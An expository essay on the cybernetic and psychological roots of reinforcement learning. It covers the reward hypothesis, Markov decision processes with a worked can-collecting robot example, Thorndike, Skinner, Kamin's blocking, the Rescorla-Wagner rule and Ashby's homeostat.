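# From Goal-Seeking Neurons to the Reward Hypothesis: The Cybernetic Roots of Reinforcement Learning

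## What reinforcement learning is and what it takes a goal to be

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. Over many attempts it shifts toward the actions that bring in more reward, without having to be shown the right action. Reinforcement learning helped produce AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and it is used in the second phase of training ChatGPT. The computing society ACM (2025) listed both as successes of reinforcement learning when it gave the 2024 Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who developed the field's main concepts and algorithms.

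The word "reinforcement" comes from laboratory research on animals. Experimental psychologists use it for an event, such as the arrival of food, that follows a behavior and makes it more likely (or, in a wider usage, less likely) to recur in the same situation. Reinforcement learning has since extended this idea into a general account of purpose. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) propose the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing a sum of rewards. Their framework is meant to cover decisions as different as setting the voltages in a robot's arm and choosing whether to go to graduate school.

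### The loop of situation, action and reward

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as an interaction between an *agent*, which learns and chooses actions, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current situation, called the *state*, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. The word "agent" doesn't imply an inner life here, so a circuit that monitors a robot's battery can be one.

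A *Markov decision process* describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each, and a table of probabilities p(s′, r | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's motor overheats after three long runs in a row, a state that records only the battery charge does not meet this condition, and the designer has to add the temperature or a count of recent runs.

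A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning, in this framework, means changing the policy.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The version here uses simpler numbers so that the reader can do the sums by hand. The robot's battery is either high or low, and each can it collects gives a reward of 1.

| Battery | Action | Reward | Battery afterwards |
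|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 3 | Low |
| High | Recharge | 0 | High |
| Low | Search | 1 | Low |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | High |

On a low battery, searching pays 1 at once and recharging pays nothing, so a robot that took account of the next reward alone would never recharge. The framework scores a policy by its *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, usually with later rewards counted for less:

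G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The number γ (gamma), the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a can that arrives one step later counts for 0.9 of a can, and one that arrives two steps later for 0.81. A robot that searches forever on a low battery collects 1, 1, 1 and so on, and its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which converges to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that alternates between searching and recharging does better. From a high battery it collects 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.79. From a low battery the same cans arrive one step later, so the return is 0.9 × 15.79, or about 14.21. Here are the four policies that always make the same choice in the same state:

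| Policy | Return from high | Return from low |
|---|---|---|
| Search always | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Search when high, recharge when low | 15.79 | 14.21 |
| Recharge when high, search when low | 0 | 10.00 |
| Recharge always | 0 | 0 |

The ranking depends on the discount rate, γ. Repeating the calculation with γ as a variable shows that recharging on a low battery beats searching only if γ is above one half. At 0.4, the robot does better to keep searching and collecting single cans. The discount rate is therefore in effect part of the robot's goal, although it is not part of the reward.

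Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For tasks that do end, such as games, designers often use a plain sum, but this can leave the agent with no reason to finish quickly. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, its return is the same whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand. Designers usually fix this by giving a reward of −1 for every step spent inside.

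Each row of the second table is a *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. The values in a row depend on one another. Under the best policy, the value of a high battery equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, 3 + 0.9 × 14.21 = 15.79. This relation is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and most of the field's algorithms use it. When outcomes are random, the expected return is an average weighted by probability. Suppose that one search in ten on a low battery finds nothing and ends in a rescue, which gives a reward of −3 and brings the robot back fully charged. The expected immediate reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and the value of a low battery under the policy of always searching falls from 10 to about 7.98.

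All these sums use the first table, which a learner normally does not have. Standard theory of Markov decision processes assumes that the decision maker knows the probabilities and rewards, and reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The robot has to try recharging to find out what it leads to. The simplest way to estimate a state's value is to average the returns that have followed it. Temporal-difference learning, the best-known contribution of Barto and Sutton, instead uses each prediction to correct the one before it.

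### Learning from a critic and learning from a teacher

Much of machine learning is *supervised learning*, in which a teacher supplies examples with the correct output attached (this image is a letter Q, that one an R), and the system adjusts itself to reduce the error between its own output and the teacher's. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a reward is an evaluation rather than a comparison between what the system did and what it should have done. The critic who issues the reward may not know what the right action was, and need not even know what the system did. For example, a critic can judge an arm movement without knowing anything about the neural firing that produced it.

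*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) gives a more everyday example, in which someone with a poor phone signal walks around watching the strength indicator. Each reading measures the signal at the present spot but doesn't show which way to move for a better one. Nor can a reading show that the spot is the best in the area, because that depends on how it compares with all the others. The caller has to try some of them, including worse ones. By contrast, someone looking up "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory recognizes the name on sight and can stop there, perhaps at the first entry. A reader who lands on Jones also knows which way to turn the pages.

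The directory search is an example of *error correction*, which is search for a target that the searcher can recognize on reaching it. The caller is doing *extremum search*, which is search for the best available outcome, and can identify that outcome only by comparison. A learner like the caller must use what it has found so far but also try things that may turn out worse, a conflict that a pupil with a teacher doesn't face. Unlike a mere searcher, it also remembers what it found, so the next time the caller needs to phone from the same area, he or she goes straight to the good spot.

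One can always turn labeled examples into a reward signal by giving larger rewards for smaller errors. Barto and Dietterich find no general way to do the reverse. For a caller looking for the best phone signal, one could define the error as the difference between the best signal and the present one, but computing it requires already knowing where the best signal is, which would make the search unnecessary. Learning from rewards doesn't require right answers, but as Barto acknowledges, learning from a single number is slower than learning from labeled examples.

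### Three meanings of "goal"

An engineer who says that a robot's goal is to collect cans could mean several things, and the differences matter a good deal in the history of reinforcement learning.

A goal can be a condition that a system maintains. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, and so does a body that holds its temperature at 37°C. From the 1940s onward, philosophers and scientists tried to say what such systems have in common, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reduces their answer to two properties. A system is plastic if it achieves an outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes compensating changes when something disturbs it. The account also covers outcomes that a system has yet to reach, such as a falcon's capture of its prey. It does not require the system to represent its aim or a designer to have intended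 it. A machine that came together by accident could qualify, and a weapon could be organized in a way that makes it hunt people its maker never meant to harm.

This account is weakest when behavior fails to reach its goal. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. The natural reply is that the cat's goal depends on what it would have done if a mouse had appeared, but Tugby argues that the obvious ways of making this precise either meet counterexamples or become empty.

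Unlike a thermostat set to 20 degrees, which can reach its goal, the can-collecting robot has a quantity to maximize, and no particular return counts as reaching the goal. A return of 15.79 is the best only because the other policies do worse. The scale also has no natural zero. In another exercise, Sutton and Barto ask the reader to prove that adding a constant to every reward in a task without end doesn't change the ranking of policies. If 3 is subtracted from every reward in the robot's table, none is above zero and every value drops by 30, but the best policy is still to search when high and recharge when low. Both robots therefore have the same policy to learn, though a psychologist might say that the first works for treats and the second works to limit its punishment.

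The goal of maintaining a condition can be rewritten as one of maximizing a quantity. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* does this by defining reward as an outcome's approximate ability to restore the body's internal balance, so an animal that pursues reward also keeps itself within its limits. This goal still differs from the robot's because its best possible result, zero deviation from balance, is recognizable, while no haul of cans can be recognized as the largest possible.

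Psychologists who study choice use "goal" more strictly, for an outcome that an animal represents and acts to bring about. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* requires that the behavior reflect knowledge of what the action leads to and that the animal want that outcome at the moment of choice. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* adds that an internal representation of the desired outcome must guide the choice. Experimenters cannot observe a rat's representations directly, so they need a behavioral test. *Hierarchical Action Control* provides one by defining an action as goal-directed if and only if it changes both when its consequences change and when the value of those consequences changes.

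*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes a kind of experiment in which researchers typically train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive. They then give the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing, so the rat cannot relearn the value of pressing from the spoiled food. The rat was acting for the sake of the food if it soon stops pressing, and out of habit if it carries on.

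Both rats learned from reward, so reward can produce behavior that has no goal in the psychologists' sense. The robot's policy is an example. It has two entries, search when high and recharge when low, neither of which refers to cans. If cans became worthless, the robot would act as before until a run of new rewards changed its policy. A robot that stored a model of what each action leads to, and used it with the current worth of a can to choose its actions, would pass the test given to the rats.

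### Where the goal sits and who sets it

The animals, machines and theories in this history, from Edward Thorndike's cats onward, differ in what serves as the goal, where it is located, who sets it, and whether it is a single number.

For Sutton and Barto, the reward serves as the goal and lies outside the agent, even when a circuit inside a robot's own body computes it. They assign anything the agent cannot change at will to the environment, and they say the reward has to belong there because it defines the task. Where to draw this boundary is partly a choice, and others draw it differently. In the diagram Murphy (2025) uses to introduce the subject in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has an internal goal and computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with that goal.

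In a machine, the designer sets the reward. Sutton and Barto warn that it should express what the designer wants done, not how to do it, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and lose the game. Animals, however, have no outside party to award them points for what they do, as Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. An animal gets a taste or a feeling of warmth, and something inside it has to turn that sensation into a score. Researchers still disagree about how this happens.

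In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the reward is always a single number, however complicated the rest of the problem is. One example is a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The state is a long list of sensor readings and ingredients, and each action sets a temperature and a stirring rate. The reward is the rate at which the vat produces the chemical.

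## Animal learning from Thorndike to Rescorla and Wagner

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates, left food outside and timed how long they took to escape. Each crate, or puzzle box, had a catch that the cat could release from inside, for example with a loop of string or a lever. A cat new to the box clawed and bit at whatever it could reach and tried to squeeze out, until it tripped the catch by accident. Thorndike let it eat and put it back in. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15, and on its twenty-fourth trial it took 7 seconds.

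Most of Thorndike's cats improved gradually and unevenly, as though success had stamped in the useful movement while the useless ones dropped away. A cat that suddenly understood how the catch worked should have become fast all at once and stayed fast. Thorndike disliked the fashion for crediting animals with insight, and New World Encyclopedia's *Edward L. Thorndike* quotes a complaint that books on the subject were "never about animal stupidity."

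Thorndike called the principle the Law of Effect. When satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and is more likely to recur there. Discomfort after a response weakens the connection. Under this law, food strengthens the connection between a situation and a movement, but the cat need not learn anything about the food.

One of Thorndike's boxes had no latch. He opened the door whenever the cat licked itself, and the cats learned to lick, although the lick shrank over time to a quick, token movement. So the experimenter can choose arbitrarily which act to reward, but what counts as a reward depends on the cat's nature.

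### Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning

Psychologists call Thorndike's procedure instrumental conditioning, because the outcome depends on what the animal does. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov instead played his dogs a sound and then gave them food whatever they did, and after enough repetitions they salivated at the sound. Braun (2020), in *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, distinguishes passively learning to expect an outcome from learning to obtain it.

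The two can conflict. In an experiment by David and Harriet Williams (1969), a disk lit up for a few seconds before grain arrived, and pigeons began to peck it, as they do with signs of food. Pecking the lit disk cancelled the grain, but many of the birds kept pecking and losing food, which is hard to explain if reward alone controls pecking.

Some researchers doubt the distinction. A rat that presses a lever and gets food might only be learning that the feel of pressing predicts food, just as it could learn that a bell does. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, replies that this knowledge would not make the rat press. A purely Pavlovian rat could expect food once the lever went down, but it would have to wait for that to happen. The rat also needs some way for the good result of one press to make it press again.

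Godfrey-Smith adds that the two kinds of learning need different machinery. For Pavlovian conditioning, suppose that one neuron responds to food and another to a bell, and both connect to a third that controls salivation. At first, only the food neuron's connection is strong enough to make the third neuron fire. If connections strengthen whenever the neurons at both ends fire together, the bell neuron's connection grows until the bell alone triggers salivation. Instrumental learning also needs the consequences of an act to feed back on the mechanism that produced it, which may be why it seems to be rarer. The survey that Godfrey-Smith relies on lists instrumental learning in bees, crabs and crickets but not in worms, although the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, shows Pavlovian conditioning. Failures to find an ability often go unpublished, so gaps in the list are weak evidence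 that the ability is absent.

### Hull's drives and Skinner's objection to purposes

Thorndike had not explained what makes food satisfying. In the 1940s Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, proposed that an event reinforces behavior by reducing a drive, the state of arousal that a bodily need produces. On this view, the animal's goal is to restore an internal condition, as in the homeostatic account of reward described earlier. But rats also work for saccharin, which is sweet but doesn't meet a need for food.

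Hull also needed to explain why animals work for things that reduce no drive. He proposed secondary reinforcement, in which a neutral event that regularly accompanies a reinforcer becomes reinforcing itself. The click of a food dispenser, for example, can reward a rat. In experiments by John Wolfe in the 1930s, chimpanzees worked for poker chips that they could exchange for grapes. Secondary reinforcement can also sustain behavior when the main reward is delayed. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviorist of the next generation, gave the example of a man who puts up storm windows in October. He won't benefit from a warmer house until January, so a more immediate reinforcer, such as a neighbor's approval, has to keep him working.

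Skinner accepted the Law of Effect but rejected the talk of goals that often came with it. He argued that a goal an animal has not yet reached cannot cause what it does now. In his account, a man walks down the street to mail a letter because of what followed similar walks in the past, and the phrase "in order to mail it" is shorthand for that history. Likewise, a pigeon that returns to where a food-producing spot used to be is doing what once produced food, and there is no need to add that it is looking for the spot.

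In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) objects that Skinner rarely knows the history behind a person's behavior. Many different pasts could lead a man to mail a letter. Dennett argues that each would have taught him the same thing, and "he learned that letters put in the box get delivered" is the kind of description Skinner wanted to avoid.

### Is the Law of Effect circular?

A more damaging charge was that the law has no content. Thorndike had defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that an animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to reach or keep. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, remarked that a critic could reduce this to "The animal does what it does because it does it." Postman thought the parody was a little unfair but that it pointed to a real difficulty. If our usual evidence that food is satisfying is that an animal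 learns when it gets food, we cannot explain the learning by saying that the food was satisfying.

Skinner answered that some stimuli strengthen the behavior before them and others don't, and that "reinforcing" is just the name for those that do. But something changes after every response, if only the feeling of having moved, so whenever learning occurs, one could call one of those changes the reinforcer.

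In his 1950 paper *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, Paul Meehl answered with a story about a Martian scientist who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure. The Martian watches a rat come to turn right almost every time in a T-shaped maze. A right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, a dynamo across the campus and the North Pole, and it leads to a cup of sunflower seeds. By changing these one at a time, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter, and that they matter much less if the rat has just eaten. The Martian then discovers that the seeds' effect extends beyond this one maze, since they also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling.

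Meehl defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one response an animal can learn. Under his Weak Law of Effect, every such stimulus will also strengthen all the other responses the animal can learn. This doesn't follow from the definition, and an experiment could refute it. Under the Strong Law, which could also be false, all learned strengthening of behavior requires a reinforcer of this kind. A scientist who has already found that sunflower seeds strengthen lever pressing and chain pulling can use them to explain why an animal learns to turn right, just as one can explain a closing door by the spring attached to it.

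The reply answers the charge that the law is empty, but it also means that evidence could refute the law. Sara Shettleworth (1975) found that food readily increased digging and rearing in hungry hamsters but had little effect on face-washing. This finding counts against the Weak Law if some other reward can train a hamster to wash its face. Meehl expected exceptions and thought that researchers could identify them.

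Dennett addresses a different circularity, explaining intelligence by assuming it. If a psychologist attributes clever behavior to a clever planner in the head, the planner still needs explaining. The Law of Effect avoids this in the same way as natural selection, because variations arise more or less at random and a mechanical process keeps those that work. Dennett also uses natural selection to explain where reinforcers come from. Animals whose behavior was strengthened by food and water outlived those whose behavior was strengthened by something useless. This gives a reason to call food a reinforcer that doesn't depend on the learning it is supposed to explain. Skinner gave a similar evolutionary account but admitted that it was little help in the laboratory, where researchers still have to test a stimulus to find out whether it reinforces behavior.

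Dennett concedes that people, and even monkeys, often choose a good action without having tried it. He extends the law of effect to cover this by supposing that evolution produced animals with an internal selecting mechanism, which rejects bad options before they can do harm. Dennett also argues that all genuine learning must work by generating candidates and testing them. He reasons that an animal hasn't learned anything if its existing design settles what it will do next, and that if chance contributes, the animal needs some way to reject bad contributions.

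Pavlovian learning is hard to fit into this argument. As Godfrey-Smith points out, an animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad might still usefully learn that one event follows another. Dennett can say that such an animal is selecting among the chance events that reach its senses, but then a "test" need not involve the consequences of the animal's actions.

### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

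Skinner believed that a reward reinforces whatever behavior it closely follows, even if the behavior did not cause it. Pigeons that got food every fifteen seconds regardless of their behavior tended to repeat what they had been doing when it arrived, and some ended up turning in circles or bowing. The equivalent assumption about Pavlovian learning was that a signal gains strength each time a significant event follows it.

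In the 1960s Leon Kamin showed that this was wrong. His rats pressed a lever for food, and they slowed down or stopped when a signal warned of a shock. Kamin measured this with a ratio that is 0.5 if the signal has no effect on pressing and 0 if pressing stops. One group of rats had 16 trials in which a noise came before a shock, then 8 in which the noise and a light came on together before the same shock. A second group had only the 8 trials with both signals. Although both groups had experienced the light with the shock 8 times, they responded differently when Kamin tested the light alone. The second group almost stopped pressing, with a median ratio of 0.05, while the first group, which had already learned about the noise, scored 0.45 and pressed nearly as usual.

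Kamin called the effect blocking. His explanation, as Pearce and Hall (1980) describe it, was that a shock loses its power to teach when a signal that fully predicts it is present. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned the idea into an equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of a signal's association with the outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. α and β set the speed of learning. α depends on how noticeable the signal is, and β depends on the outcome. λ (lambda) is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, so the bracket measures surprise, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected from those signals.

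For Kamin's experiment, let λ be 100 and αβ be 0.2 for both signals. The noise begins at zero and gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 on its first trial. On the second trial the surprise is only 80, so it gains 16 and reaches 36. After 16 trials it stands at 97.2. The light now joins it, and each signal gains a fifth of whatever surprise remains:

| Trial with both signals | Surprise, noise already trained | Light afterwards | Surprise, no earlier training | Light afterwards |
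|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 60 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 36 | 39.2 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 49.2 |

After the same eight pairings, the light has a strength of 1.4 in one group and 49.2 in the other. Kamin also found that blocking weakened if the shock became stronger when the light first appeared. A stronger shock raises λ in the equation. If λ rises to 150, the surprise on the first joint trial is 52.8 and the light gains 10.6 on that trial.

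The equation also predicts, oddly, that a signal can weaken even when the shock always follows it. Suppose a noise and a light have each separately reached 100, and the experimenter now presents them together before the usual shock. The rat expects 200 and gets 100, so the surprise is −100 and each signal loses 20. With more trials, both fall toward 50. Rescorla and others found losses of this kind in rats.

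Other results don't fit the equation. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, and later drank lime alone. Rats given unsweetened lime afterwards liked orange more than rats given sweetened lime did, as if they had worked out that the orange was the source of the sugar. The equation can't explain this because it updates only the signals present on a trial, and the second drink contained no orange. Despite such failures, Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, rank the model among the most influential in experimental psychology, with uses ranging from color aftereffects to human judgments of correlation. Barto and Sutton later drew on it for their own learning rules, and neuroscientists for their accounts of dopamine.

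The rule is a form of error correction, in the sense introduced earlier. The shock shows what the rat should have expected, so the rat has a teaching signal for its predictions, even if it has none for its actions. The equation doesn't specify what the rat should do about the shock, or even that shocks are bad.

### Latent learning and devaluation

Maze experiments in Edward Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley had already cast doubt on Meehl's Strong Law, that all learned strengthening needs a reinforcer. Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days but found some on the eleventh. The next day, its errors dropped to about the level of the rats that had always had food.

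A single meal could hardly have stamped in 14 correct turns, especially since it followed a run that also included many wrong ones. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to use it until they were fed. Psychologists call this latent learning. It suggests that reward can affect whether an animal uses what it knows, as well as what it learns.

Defenders of the Law of Effect replied that the unfed rats had received other rewards, such as the satisfaction of their curiosity or their removal from the maze at the end. Dennett considers such drives an invention to save the theory. By Meehl's standard, the reply is legitimate if one can show that the proposed reward also strengthens other behavior. Later experiments found that monkeys would work for a look out of a window, so the idea that satisfying curiosity is rewarding is not absurd. But that idea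 doesn't explain why the errors fell so suddenly after the rats found food.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) tested more directly whether a rat presses a lever in order to get the food. They used devaluation, the method described earlier of spoiling a food after training, but with two foods. Each rat earned one kind of pellet by pressing the lever and received the other kind free. Adams and Dickinson then gave each rat an injection that made it ill, some after eating the earned pellets and others after eating the free ones.

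When the lever was available again, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. General sickness can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and both had learned to dislike a food they used to eat in that box. Illness had never followed a press, either. The rats must have learned which food pressing produced and combined this with how they now felt about that food. Thorndike's law can't explain this, because under it food strengthens a connection without becoming part of it. Skinner's account is also hard to reconcile with the result, because pressing had brought both groups food they liked at the time.

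A similar result exists for Pavlovian learning. Texas Wesleyan University's *Theoretical Accounts of Classical Conditioning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla taught rats that a light came before a loud noise, then played the noise to some of them until they stopped reacting to it. The light lost its effect on those rats' behavior too. They had evidently learned to expect the noise after the light, not just to react fearfully to the light.

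Thorndike's description does seem to fit some behavior. Adams (1982) found that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the food had been made unappealing, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as before. Enough repetition had apparently made pressing a habit. But even after long training, rats that can choose between two levers, each delivering a different food, often still take the food's value into account.

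## Ashby's homeostat and the goal of staying within limits

Skinner objected that a goal an animal has not yet reached cannot cause what it does now. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gets around this objection by defining purposeful behavior as behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal steers the next movement to shrink that gap. The gap exists now, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose but a clock doesn't, even though its maker had one, because its hands aren't moving toward any final condition. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The 1943 paper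 also compared machines that overcorrect with patients with a damaged cerebellum, who swing a glass of water more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

Feedback helps only if it acts in the right direction. Whenever the plane tilts, an autopilot with its connections reversed will tilt it further. An engineer can check an autopilot's wiring, but no one does this for a brain. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a brain could arrive at the right connections without anyone to arrange them. His standard example in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the flames, stalk them or walk almost into them. An experienced cat sits where it is comfortably warm, and moves as the fire flares up or dies down.

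### Adaptation as stability

Ashby proposed that behavior is adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. Essential variables are the quantities that survival depends on, such as body temperature. He put the limits for blood sugar at about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. If the level drops, the liver releases sugar and the animal's appetite grows. If it rises, the pancreas secretes more insulin. The definition also covers learned behavior. An antelope that travels to a river to drink is regulating the water in its blood, as it does when it sweats less, but the causal chain is longer and passes through the environment. Ashby described the parts of a car in the same way, noting that the roof keeps the passengers' skin dry and the springs limit the stress on their bones.

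Formally, adaptive behavior is the behavior of a stable system made up of the animal and its surroundings. The system is stable if every essential variable stays within its limits after a disturbance.

Ashby's idea of stability is broad enough that he was content to say a pendulum seeks the center of its swing. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have to exclude the pendulum, because they counted behavior as purposeful only if the object supplied its own energy, and a pendulum gets its energy from whoever pushes it. Yet Ashby's definition of adaptation as stability seems too narrow for people. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and admitted that the question was hard to answer. He meant the definition mainly for simpler animals, and left out behavior that serves reproduction.

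Stability is also a property of a whole system, which makes the kitten's problem difficult. Two stable systems can become unstable when joined, and two unstable ones can become stable. Whether a neuron did the right thing therefore depends on what the rest of the body and the world were doing. In Ashby's example, an engine driver bends an elbow to close the throttle, but the same movement opens it if the driver crosses to the other side of the cab. So a designer can't build a brain by specifying the correct behavior of each part.

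### Four magnets and a table of random numbers

Ashby built the homeostat to show how a machine's interacting parts could reach stability on their own. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The farther a magnet swung from its central position, the more current its unit sent out. That current flowed through coils in all four units and pushed on their magnets, so each magnet affected itself and the other three. Each of the sixteen connections had two controls, one for the direction of the push and one for its strength.

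Under some settings the machine was stable, and when an operator pushed one magnet aside, all four moved and then returned to the center. Under other settings, the push grew as it passed from unit to unit. In a simplified example, one unit is connected only to itself, and its deviation is multiplied by a fixed number every second. If the number is 0.5, a push of 4° shrinks to 2° and then 1°. If it is 1.5, the same push grows to 6°, 9° and 13.5°, and exceeds 45° after six seconds.

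A second feedback loop began to operate at about 45°. The magnets' positions represented essential variables, and 45° was their limit. A magnet that crossed it closed a relay, which moved a stepping switch to its next position and replaced some of the connection settings with new ones. Ashby had taken the values on the switches from a published table of random numbers. If the magnet was still beyond the limit two or three seconds later, the switch moved again. Once the magnet came back within the limit, the switch stayed where it was. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations.

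In one test with a single unit, Ashby reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from the center, and the switch moved once, to a setting that happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a glass fiber, which he hadn't thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable, then switched settings until it was stable with the fiber in place. When he removed the fiber, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on it.

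Ashby called a system with this second loop *ultrastable*. An ultrastable autopilot with reversed connections would make the roll worse until the plane tilted past the limit, then change its connections until one set leveled the plane. Di Paolo (2006) describes such a system as a regulator that can reorganize itself to deal with a second type of disturbance and says that, seen this way, it has learned. One can also describe the same machine as a single larger system that includes the switches and follows fixed laws until it comes to rest.

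### Punishment without reward

The homeostat could be trained in a limited way. Ashby connected three units and acted as the trainer. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved in the same direction, he forced the third past its limit. He had to do this twice before the second magnet moved the opposite way, on the third test, and it continued to do so afterwards.

Ashby treated punishment as stimulation strong enough to change the settings in the nervous system. He said less about reward, which he treated as the supply of something, such as food, whose absence would act as a punishment. He assumed that training by reward was not essentially different from training by punishment. Under Thorndike's law, satisfaction strengthens the connection that led to it, but nothing in the homeostat strengthens a successful setting. The setting stays in place because no magnet crosses a limit and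 causes it to change.

Ashby used "trial and error" to describe a process in which an organism starts making trials only when something irritates it and continues until one brings relief. Each trial lasts for a while, and a new trial is different from the last one but no more likely to be right. Later, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he complained that "trial and error" was a poor name for something that involves many trials and ends in a success, and suggested "hunt and stick." He also pointed out that the hunt is random only to an observer who cannot see the table of numbers, since anyone with a copy could predict every move.

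This search falls between the directory search and the hunt for a phone signal described earlier. Like the reader of the directory, the homeostat can stop as soon as it succeeds, and like a caller who will settle for any spot where the call goes through, it accepts any setting that works. But a failed setting doesn't indicate which one to try next.

### Who sets the limits

The homeostat's goal is a set of limits that Ashby chose and built into its relays. He thought that heredity sets such limits in animals. Genes are too few to specify every connection in a brain, but by his count they would need to specify only about six things to make an animal ultrastable, including which variables are essential and how far each may stray before the connections change. A mutation that added one useful switch of this kind could improve an animal's chances of survival, so natural selection could assemble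 the system gradually.

Changing the sensor also changes the goal. Suppose an ultrastable machine keeps its input between 0 and 10, and a sensor turns some outside quantity *a* into the input 5*a* − 20. The machine will settle on connections that hold *a* between 4 and 6. With a sensor that transmits 5*a* + 5 instead, the same machine will hold *a* between −1 and 1. Ashby's more practical example was a mobile machine that seeks bright places. With a red filter in front of its sensor it would seek red places, and with a green filter it would seek green ones.

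This protection fails without the signal. Ashby cited the case of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a baby she had crawled over rocks until the skin was gone from her hands and knees, and her mother several times smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. Because she could not feel these injuries, they did not prompt her to change what she was doing.

An animal of this kind has many essential variables, and its goal is to keep all of them within limits. It doesn't need to work out how much warmth is worth how much water as long as it can have enough of both. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch and Pitts similarly concluded that the ends of feedback systems in general may have no common measure. When two circuits would produce opposite actions, such as swallowing and inhaling, one has to inhibit the other. They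 reported that rats at a certain level of starvation preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. Assigning a single value to each of the three can't reproduce these circular preferences, though the rats still had to choose.

### No better or worse inside the limits

The homeostat's second loop responds only to whether a magnet is inside or outside its limits. A magnet resting at 40° doesn't trigger the switches any more than one at the center does, so the machine stops searching once it has a tolerable setting, even if a better one exists. Ashby knew, however, that conditions inside an animal vary by degrees. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he gave the example of an animal that passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst. A. Harry Klopf later replaced regulation with maximization in his theory that neurons seek their own reward.

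Random disturbances partly substitute for a ranking of the homeostat's settings. A magnet resting at 40° needs a smaller push to cross the limit and lose its setting than one resting at the center. Ashby concluded that, under frequent small disturbances, the settings that last tend to keep the variables well within their limits. But this process favors settings that are hard to dislodge, and it removes the others only when a disturbance pushes a variable past its limit.

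He also admitted that the homeostat had almost no memory. If it adapted to one environment, then to a second, and then returned to the first, it had to adapt from scratch. A child, by contrast, still remembers two times two after learning two times three.

The homeostat could sometimes find one setting that worked in two environments. Ashby reversed a connection from time to time, and the machine changed settings until it reached one that was stable both ways. This search soon becomes impractical as the number of environments grows. If one setting in ten suits any given environment, then one in a hundred suits two and one in 10²⁰ suits twenty. At ten trials a second, finding one that suits all twenty would take about 300 billion years.

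Memory helps only if the environment has some regularity. Ashby (1953) noted in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that without such regularity, the cortex can do no better than search at random.

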